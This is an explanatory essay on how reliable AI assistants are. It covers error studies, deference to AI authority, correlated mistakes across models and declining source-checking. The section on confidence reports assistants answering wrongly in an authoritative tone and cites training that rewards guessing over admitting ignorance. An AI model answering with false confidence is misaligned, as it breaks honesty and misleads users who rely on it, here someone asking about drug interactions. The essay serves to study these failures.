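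AI assistants still varied widely in accuracy in 2026. Before that year's US midterm elections, the Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, tested seven assistants on real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. 5.9% of answers had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings.

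In the EBU study, by contrast, all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of responses. So a user can't assume that assistants are equally good on a given subject, or that the best on one subject is the best on another.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading models the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions, from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. The errors included giving outdated figures and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question, so getting a correct answer once doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly again.

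An average can also hide a few very bad answers. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services and found that every model's answers varied widely in quality, with a long tail of poor ones. None of these results gives the woman an error rate for drug interactions, which would require testing her version of the assistant on questions about drugs.

### Whether confidence is a guide

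A speaker who sounds unsure when she is likely to be wrong warns her listeners. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Users of a well-calibrated system could rely on its confident answers and check the rest.

The evidence suggests that an assistant's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Broadcasters in the EBU study complained that assistants sounded just as authoritative when they were wrong. When a user asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, one assistant replied that this was a misconception, perhaps from a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. Assistants in the study declined only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that between August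 2024 and August 2025 chatbots stopped declining to answer questions about the news and their share of false answers nearly doubled.

OpenAI researchers cited by the EBU blame training and tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

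Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that leading models still gave "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates". But these findings concern tone and willingness to answer, and a model's answers can sound overconfident even if it gives well-calibrated probabilities when asked. Measuring calibration would require comparing the stated probabilities for a large set of answers with how often those answers were right.

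### Compared with what?

An error rate of 20% would be a good reason to avoid an assistant if the alternative erred 2% of the time, but not if it erred 40% of the time. The EBU study rated only assistants, so it doesn't show how they compare with the alternatives.

Two other studies compare assistants with web searches. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from conversational AI as from searching for themselves. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions built on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely to challenge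 the falsehoods. But Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

So for some purposes, an assistant seems to be at least as good as the search it replaces. It may still be worse than a pharmacist or the medicine's leaflet, although a pharmacist may not be available at night.

### Should she set her own judgement aside?

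Even if the woman finds good test results for her assistant on questions like hers, she still has to decide how much weight to give its answer against her own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons people would otherwise weigh, rather than just being added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, known as preemption, from action to belief.

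The main argument for always deferring to an authority is its track record. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a user on 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the assistant will be right in about 89% of those disagreements. If the user always follows the assistant, she is right 95% of the time. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy drops to 82.5%.

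Lackey objects that someone who has put all her own reasons aside has no grounds for rejecting an outrageous claim. If a trusted authority told her that some group deserved to be enslaved, she would have to believe it. A defender of preemption could reply that such a claim shows the speaker is no authority, but the listener can reach that conclusion only by using the reasons she was supposed to have set aside. Lackey also argues that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities, because they have learned to trust the authorities they most need to question. She would rather treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh along with everything else.

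Lange argues that these objections are stronger for AI. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has considered whatever they know, and the system doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a person might. Suppose the woman has liver disease and never mentioned it. The advice to take paracetamol may be sound for most people on warfarin and still be wrong for her. Overruling the assistant at random made her less accurate in the example above, but she could become more accurate by overruling it only when she knows something relevant that it lacked.

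Lange therefore proposes a "total evidence" view, on which an AI system's output counts as a reason alongside the user's own. In practice, the user defers by default to a system with demonstrated superiority, but withholds or reconsiders if any of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
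- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

This view is closer to preemption than its name suggests, since a user who finds none of these conditions defers. It is also hard to apply. A layperson may know about her own liver, but she is badly placed to discover a systematic bias, and a general assistant has no single validated domain. Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify as authorities, and gives narrow medical imaging tools as the nearest examples. The default to defer therefore doesn't apply to most questions people ask a general assistant, and its answer is one piece of evidence among others.

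The condition about disagreement matters most to the woman with two contradictory answers. Under it, if both assistants have good records, she should stop deferring to either, which is sensible when a mistake could cause a bleed. She still needs the pharmacist to find out which answer is right.

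## What is agreement worth when sources share their errors?

Suppose the second assistant had instead agreed with the first and told the woman on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen. How much the second answer adds to the first depends on how the second assistant arrived at it. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs, even though each follower is as reliable as he is.

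### The evidence in a second answer

Call the claim that she should avoid ibuprofen H, and write X(H) and Y(H) for the two assistants' answers in its favour. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of H by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The answer from X therefore multiplies the odds by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)

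and once she has that answer, the one from Y multiplies them by a further

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, this further ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence about H. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Even a source that agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

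Suppose each assistant is right 95% of the time and the woman starts with even odds on H. X's answer multiplies the odds by 19, so she can be 95% confident in H. If the assistants' errors are independent, Y's answer multiplies the odds by 19 again and her confidence rises to 99.7%. Now suppose Y repeats X on a random 40% of questions and works out its own answer on the rest. Y then agrees with X 97% of the time when X is right and 43% of the time when X is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 97/43, or about 2.3, and her confidence rises to 97.7%.

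Goldman describes two ways a second source's opinion could add evidence to the first's. The second source might reach its opinion independently, as two eyewitnesses do, or two laboratories running separate experiments. Or it might start from the first source's reasons but test them against objections the first never considered. A second assistant that restates the same health-service page as the first does neither, whereas a pharmacist who has read the trials could do either.

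A small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary scientists. Likewise, four assistants that agree don't automatically outweigh one pharmacist who disagrees.

*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add nothing, and argues that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may choose whom to follow. If five companies had each compared medical websites and chosen the same one, their choice would be some evidence that the site is accurate, even though their assistants then only repeat it. But this is compatible with the likelihood ratio, since the assistants would be more likely to agree on a correct page than on an incorrect one.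 Their choice would be much weaker evidence if the companies had picked the site because it was popular or free to copy.

The philosopher Barnett offers a test that is easier to apply. If one could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than the belief of one alone. The woman can ask herself whether she would have expected the two assistants to agree even if their advice were wrong.

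### When a whole group copies one source

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why independent opinions are valuable in a large group. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, states it for an odd number of people who choose between two options by majority vote. If each person is right with the same probability, above one half, and they err independently, adding people makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry, describes both conclusions as controversial, and researchers have since put much work into finding conditions under which they fail.

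A majority of 101 independent people, each right 60% of the time, is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead copy one source that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, so each has a good reason to switch. But the majority's accuracy falls from about 98% to 90%, because all 101 votes are now right or wrong together.

The result reverses once the source is right more than about 98% of the time, because copying it then makes both the individuals and the majority more accurate. The break-even point depends on how accurate people are without the source. If each is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 84% of the time, which is less often than the source that is right 90% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, as may happen when a myth is widespread, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. This makes a good case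 for sharing one source on technical questions where most people would otherwise be guessing.

Another argument for the shared source is that usually nobody counts the votes. The woman would benefit from the majority's 98% accuracy only if someone polled the 101 people and told her the result. Otherwise she has only her own judgement, which is right 60% of the time, so a source that is right 90% of the time is a large improvement. Independence benefits a group only if its members can compare opinions, for example through an election, a scientific review or a conversation between neighbours.

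Even partial copying can remove most of the benefit of independent judgement while making each person only somewhat more accurate. In the model that Karge analyses, each person follows an outside opinion leader with some probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Suppose each of the 101 people follows the 90% source with a probability of 30%. When the source is right, the majority is almost certainly right too. When it is wrong, each person is right with a probability of only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the majority is nearly always wrong. The majority is therefore right about 90.5% of the time, compared with 90% if everyone always copied the source, while each person's own accuracy rises only from 60% to 69%.

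In this example, the danger begins when people follow the source more than one time in six, because a wrong source then pulls each person's accuracy below one half. Karge shows that if the source is only as accurate as everyone else, the correlation between two people's votes equals the square of the probability of following it. At one time in six, the correlation is about 0.03, which would be easy to miss in a survey.

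### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The human evaluators err independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

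Kleinberg and Raghavan proved their result under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking must be better on average than the runner-up on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires later must do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate people are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, even though the two hires together would be better if both firms used people. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires later gets the runner-up on the same ranking, whereas an independent ranking would give it a new assessment of the remaining candidates.

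The incentive problem in hiring also applies to beliefs. Each of the 101 people gains by switching to the 90% source, so none has a reason to preserve the independence that made the majority reliable. But the theorem doesn't show that sharing an assistant makes beliefs worse, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, whereas any number of people can believe the same truth about ibuprofen. It also doesn't cover every better algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would lead both firms to the best candidates.

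Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, even though Raghavan co-wrote the earlier paper. They reject the common objection that it shuts more people out of work, since if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates will be unemployed however firms rank them. They take the loss of information more seriously. If the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of the algorithms it replaces, diversity is better. But everyone could use a single ensemble of those algorithms, which would do at least as well as the diverse system and often better, though they are unsure whether this is practical. For assistants, an ensemble would also require underlying models that make different mistakes.

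### Two ways to measure the overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for cases where two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Independent errors would overlap by chance at a rate of p₁p₂, and the rest of the overlap comes from the correlation. If both models have an error rate of 5%, false agreement is 0.25% when their errors are independent and 2.15% when the correlation is 0.4, more than eight times as high. False agreement can never exceed the error rate of the more accurate model.

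With the same numbers, a second model would expose 95% of the first model's mistakes by disagreeing if their errors were independent, but only 57% if the correlation were 0.4. The formula applies only to claims that a model either accepts or rejects, because on an open question two models can both be wrong and still give different answers.

For larger panels, statisticians use the effective number of sources, meaning how many fully independent sources would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose n sources give numerical estimates with equal variances, and each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. For independent sources it would be 1/n, so the effective number is

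n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Two sources whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.4 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. As the number of such sources grows, their effective number approaches 1/r, so they are never worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

Both formulas use correlations between pairs, but Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that these don't determine how often a whole panel fails at once. Suppose, for example, that three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one arrangement, a different pair of models fails on each of three questions and none fails on the fourth. In another, all three fail on one question and each fails alone on one of the others. Every pair fails together on exactly one question in both arrangements, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But in the first, at least one model is right on every question, while in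 the second, all three are wrong on one question in four.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

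In Kim and colleagues' study, more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Most of the models in Kim and colleagues' study are now out of date, so the trend matters more than the averages.

Later results suggest the overlap persists in newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the effective number 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79,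 so people's errors also overlap, but much less.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because the dataset deliberately includes sentences that people read differently, and the models may have agreed on a defensible reading that most annotators didn't share. But Kohli also found effective numbers between 2 and 2.5 on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 89% of the time.

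Chen's study covers the newest models and the most companies, with 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models, which anyone can download. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, so joint failures were more common than this usual measure suggests. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a joint failure. Chen also posed graduate-level science questions without answer options, and on 12.7% of them every model tested was wrong.

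In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, a test closer to what people ask assistants. On questions where models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though with only three wrong options, chance would account for some of that agreement. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

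A user might also ask the same assistant several times and trust an answer that it repeats. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people in a university course collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in about three-quarters of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. Repetition was still some evidence of correctness in every comparison, but it was weaker evidence for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller model from the same family. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. The two smaller Claude models also shared wrong answers with the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

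Numerical estimates are a clean test of whether sources share errors, because independent errors in opposite directions should cancel out when averaged. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers if they come from one model and about 1.7 if they come from different models. But all the models were open-weight and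 fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to leading assistants.

### Does it help to mix model families?

If shared errors come from a common maker, the woman would do better to choose a second assistant from a different company. According to the evidence, this lowers the correlation between the assistants' errors, but often not by much. Chen measured this correlation for 15 models on two sets of questions. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using two kinds of classifier that take a model's internal activations as input instead of its written answer.

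| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

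Other studies found less evidence that models from the same family are especially alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any extra correlation between them. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answers, the groups reflected ability rather than maker, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Manrique and colleagues counted shared correct answers as well as shared errors, and two good models will often agree just because both are right.

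Gorbett and colleagues found that lower correlation didn't reliably reduce false agreement, which also depends on each model's error rate. Suppose two models from one family each have an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.36. Under their formula, the false agreement rate is 1.96%. Replacing one with a model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers it to about 1.49%. But if the replacement has an error rate of 8%, false agreement is 1.94%, almost the same as before the swap. A user who switches to a less accurate assistant for the sake of diversity may therefore gain nothing.

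The studies also disagree because they use different comparisons: panels show little or no gain over the best single model but look much better against an average one. Kohli's panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points on the main dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. In the Fermi study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams that each used only one of them, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model team. The 15 models in the Colombian study were right 74.6% of the time on average. The majority vote beat that average by nearly ten points and beat 11 of the 15 models individually.

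The comparison with an average model is often the relevant one for someone like the woman, because she doesn't know which assistant is best at drug questions. If she did, she could generally use that one.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) gives the clearest case of a panel beating its best member. Fifteen models estimated the probabilities of events on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Douven used 160 older questions to set each model's weight, then tested the weights on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The weighted combination was more accurate than any single model. This suggests that the models had different information and that a simple majority vote lost some of it. However, the method needs past questions with known answers, which a company could collect but an ordinary user could not. Kohli, by contrast, tried weighting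 the judges by accuracy and recovered at most 11% of the shortfall that correlation had caused. Forecasting may differ from judging sentences in this way, or 94 questions may be too few to settle the matter.

### Why the errors are shared

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective. Two assistants usually decide autonomously, since neither has access to the other's answer. But their perspectives may not differ, because their makers trained them on many of the same texts with similar methods.

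The component-sharing hypothesis in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is a version of this idea. It holds that systems built from the same data or models tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people. Kim and colleagues' results partly support it. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. But most of the agreement persisted even when models shared neither, so common components of these kinds can't fully explain it.

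Accuracy itself may explain some of the rest. As models improve, they stop making the mistakes that other models avoid, and the mistakes that remain tend to be on questions where the available text is wrong, missing or misleading for every model. The hardest questions in the Colombian study fit this account. One depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. On others, the right answer was "none of the above" or "both", but the models favoured a specific, plausible option. A revised warning about warfarin could cause a similar shared error, because all models trained before the revision would have learned the old advice.

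Some questions are harder than others for both people and machines, which also makes errors correlate without a common source. Kohli used human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, and it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. But a question that is easy for people may be hard for a model, so difficulty's true share could be larger. In the Fermi study, all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and this tendency accounted for a median of 17% of the error that each model repeated on a given question. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to know what caused the rest, but removing questions with suspect answer keys made little difference.

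Retrieval could raise or lower these figures. Neither Manrique and colleagues nor Douven let their models use the internet, so their results concern what the models had learned in training. Looking up current guidance would correct a model that had learned outdated advice, but assistants that all retrieved the same faulty page would share its errors.

### What a second assistant can do for her

Suppose again that two assistants each answer a yes-or-no drug question wrongly 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors. They will give the same answer about 94% of the time, and about 2.3% of those shared answers will be wrong. So if the woman acts only when they agree, she cuts her risk of following a wrong answer by about half. On the remaining 6% of questions they disagree, and she should ask someone else. But if she assumed that their errors were independent, she would put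 the risk after agreement at about 0.3%, roughly an eighth of the true figure.

She doesn't know the real correlation for drug questions, and it probably varies from one question to the next. For a well-known warning, both assistants are likely to be right, and the second adds little because there was little doubt. For outdated advice that both learned from the same source, the correlation could be close to 1.

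Occasional disagreement among assistants is not a cause for alarm. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a panel can look divided even when its majority is very reliable. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. With three such advisers, one disagrees with the other two 27% of the time. If three assistants almost never disagree on hard questions, they are either extremely accurate or sharing errors, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

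She also learns more if she asks each assistant separately and then compares the answers. If she shows one assistant's answer to another, any agreement that follows may come from the exchange. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let their models read one another's estimates and revise their own, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the models shared hardly changed.

She could also ask each assistant twice, once whether the combination is safe and once whether it is dangerous. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims like this because a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so anyone can detect the error without knowing the answer. But the test doesn't catch a model whose two answers are consistent with each other and wrong.

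A second source is more useful if it doesn't depend on the same texts. If a pharmacist also erred 5% of the time, but with a correlation of only 0.1 with the assistant, about 0.8% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, compared with 2.3% for the two assistants. Before she opens a third assistant, it would help to check whether the first two link to the same page. If they do, the leaflet in the box is probably a better third source.

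## Who keeps checking once an assistant is trusted?

The leaflet in the woman's medicine box is a good third source only while somebody keeps it up to date, and the same is true of the web pages that assistants draw on. Publishers, experts and volunteers spend time or money on this work, and some of them get readers or customers in return. If people trust an assistant enough to stop looking anywhere else, fewer readers and customers will come, and some of the work may stop.

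### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Economists have studied a version of this problem in financial markets. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) asked whether a price can reflect everything traders could find out, if finding out costs money. In their model, traders can pay a cost c to learn one part of a risky asset's return, and nobody can learn the rest. Traders who pay buy when the news is good, which pushes the price up. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to returns, so they can infer some of the news.

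Suppose the price revealed all the discoverable news. Each trader who pays for research could then stop paying, read the price and do just as well. If they all stopped, the price would contain no news, and a trader could profit by starting again. Neither situation can last, so the market would have no equilibrium.

Noise solves the problem. If the supply of the asset also varies at random, traders can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a short supply, so research earns a return. In equilibrium, some traders pay for research, others don't, and both groups do equally well. The squared correlation between the price and the discoverable news is then

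1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n,

where a is the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of the discoverable part of the return divided by that of the undiscoverable part. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.1, the result is 0.78, and halving the cost of research raises it to 0.89. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula, because a noisier price draws more traders into research, which exactly makes up for the noise.

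### From traders to users, experts and publishers

The same reasoning applies to an assistant's answers. If they contained everything anyone had found out about drug interactions, the woman would gain nothing by opening the page behind an answer. A pharmacist who had read the trials could give her no better advice than the assistant. A medical website that paid someone to revise its pages would get no visitors in return. If all three stopped their work, the answers would go out of date, and checking would become worthwhile again only after errors had built up.

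A single user faces a similar choice. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and acting on a wrong one wastes an hour. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves six minutes on average, so it is worth making. If the assistant improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, a check saves 36 seconds and is no longer worth making. If a million users each asked the worse assistant one question and checked the answer, they would catch all its mistakes, provided their checks worked. With the better assistant, none of them checks, and about 10,000 are left with a wrong answer. The average user still loses less time to mistakes than checking would take. But nobody notices the errors and reports them, so the next person to ask gets them too.

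The comparison with a market is loose. A trader who finds that a price is wrong can profit from it, and his trades also move the price closer to the correct value. If the woman finds that an answer is wrong, she gains only the right answer, and the assistant may keep giving the wrong one to others. Traders also learn from many past prices how far to rely on the next, whereas someone who took bad drug advice may never find out that it was bad. People could therefore stop checking too early, with nothing to prompt them to start again.

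In other respects, the problem is milder for assistants. Universities, hospitals and regulators study drug interactions whether or not anyone visits their websites, so the paradox fits commercial publishers and volunteers better than pharmacology. Some facts, such as the boiling point of water, hardly need a second investigation, and dropping pointless checks can be a gain. Grossman and Stiglitz also left open how much information a society should pay for.

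### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because they appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 18% of all searches, and someone with a simple question may not need another page anyway. A later paper on these data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), therefore makes no causal claim.

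Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension hid Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people who couldn't. People who saw the summaries didn't search more because of them, or say they found information measurably more easily. Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks.

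People who use standalone chatbots for news say they click through to sources more often than click counts suggest. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 27 countries and territories, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to roughly four in nine of those users. Some of them probably overstate how often they click, and they tend to be unusually interested in news. Among people who do click, chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they wanted to verify the information or learn about its source. So a minority may be checking more carefully than the click counts suggest.

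A low click rate doesn't show that people believe wrong answers, because they can reject an answer without clicking on anything. To test whether people believe wrong answers, researchers have to deliberately give them wrong advice and see who follows it. Professional training doesn't guarantee that people use AI advice well. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite research in which experts, such as radiologists, often misinterpreted AI recommendations. But experts who misinterpret a recommendation may be ignoring good advice rather than following bad advice, so this is only indirect evidence of over-reliance.

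### Belief offloading and lost skill

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes delegating an inquiry from offloading a belief. Someone who asks an assistant to collect the arguments about a policy and then makes up her own mind has delegated the inquiry, whereas someone who accepts a claim mainly because the assistant endorsed it has offloaded the belief. The paper's definition of offloading has three conditions: the assistant's output helped to cause the belief, the person reasons or acts on it, and she continues to do so over time. The woman with the headache meets the first two when she takes paracetamol, and the third if she takes it for her next headache without asking again.

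A pharmacist's customer could meet the same conditions, and Hardwig wouldn't consider that irrational. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an assistant composes and frames claims instead of just passing on someone else's belief, but pharmacists frame their advice too. Their account is more useful for beliefs that support other beliefs. If the woman lets an assistant decide which news sources are reliable, she may then accept whatever those sources report. Checking one report later wouldn't necessarily lead her to reconsider the sources. The account is conceptual, though, and they don't measure how often this happens.

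Checking also takes knowledge and skill, which people may not acquire if an assistant does the work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments. *Agentivism* (2026) describes research in which learners who used AI wrote better essays without a matching gain in knowledge. These results concern particular tasks, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) concludes that current evidence doesn't show that AI use causes long-term structural decline. Failing to learn something is also different from losing an ability, but a person who never learned that ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding is no better at spotting a wrong answer about it than one who has forgotten.

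### What happens to the sources

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, summaries appeared on about 42% of searches and reduced clicks to outside websites by 0.23 for each of those searches, so the websites lost roughly one visit for every ten searches overall. This is the clearest estimate of the effect on publishers, but it covers only desktop users of one browser.

Figures for publishers' total losses are larger but harder to attribute to AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. But that period began before ChatGPT was released and about two years before Google introduced its AI summaries. The Review also reports that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website.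 In Pew Research Center's data from a year earlier, people already left about two-thirds of results pages without clicking a result, and most of those pages had no AI summary.

Researchers have also found declines in sources that volunteers write. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell because people turned to AI tools. They describe a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. Another study that Agarwal and Sen discuss compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages that Google's summaries had presumably not affected. This helps separate the effect of the summaries from a general decline, but something else could have affected English articles at the same time.

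How much the public record loses when Stack Overflow gets fewer questions depends on which questions disappear. It loses little if programmers now ask an assistant beginner's questions that have already been answered many times, but much more if experienced programmers stop discussing new problems there. A large number of new articles can also hide a loss. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article around its list. Software that detects AI text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it, but its substance is the model's answer. An assistant that later retrieves the article is retrieving its own earlier answer. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results could narrow the record in a similar way, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

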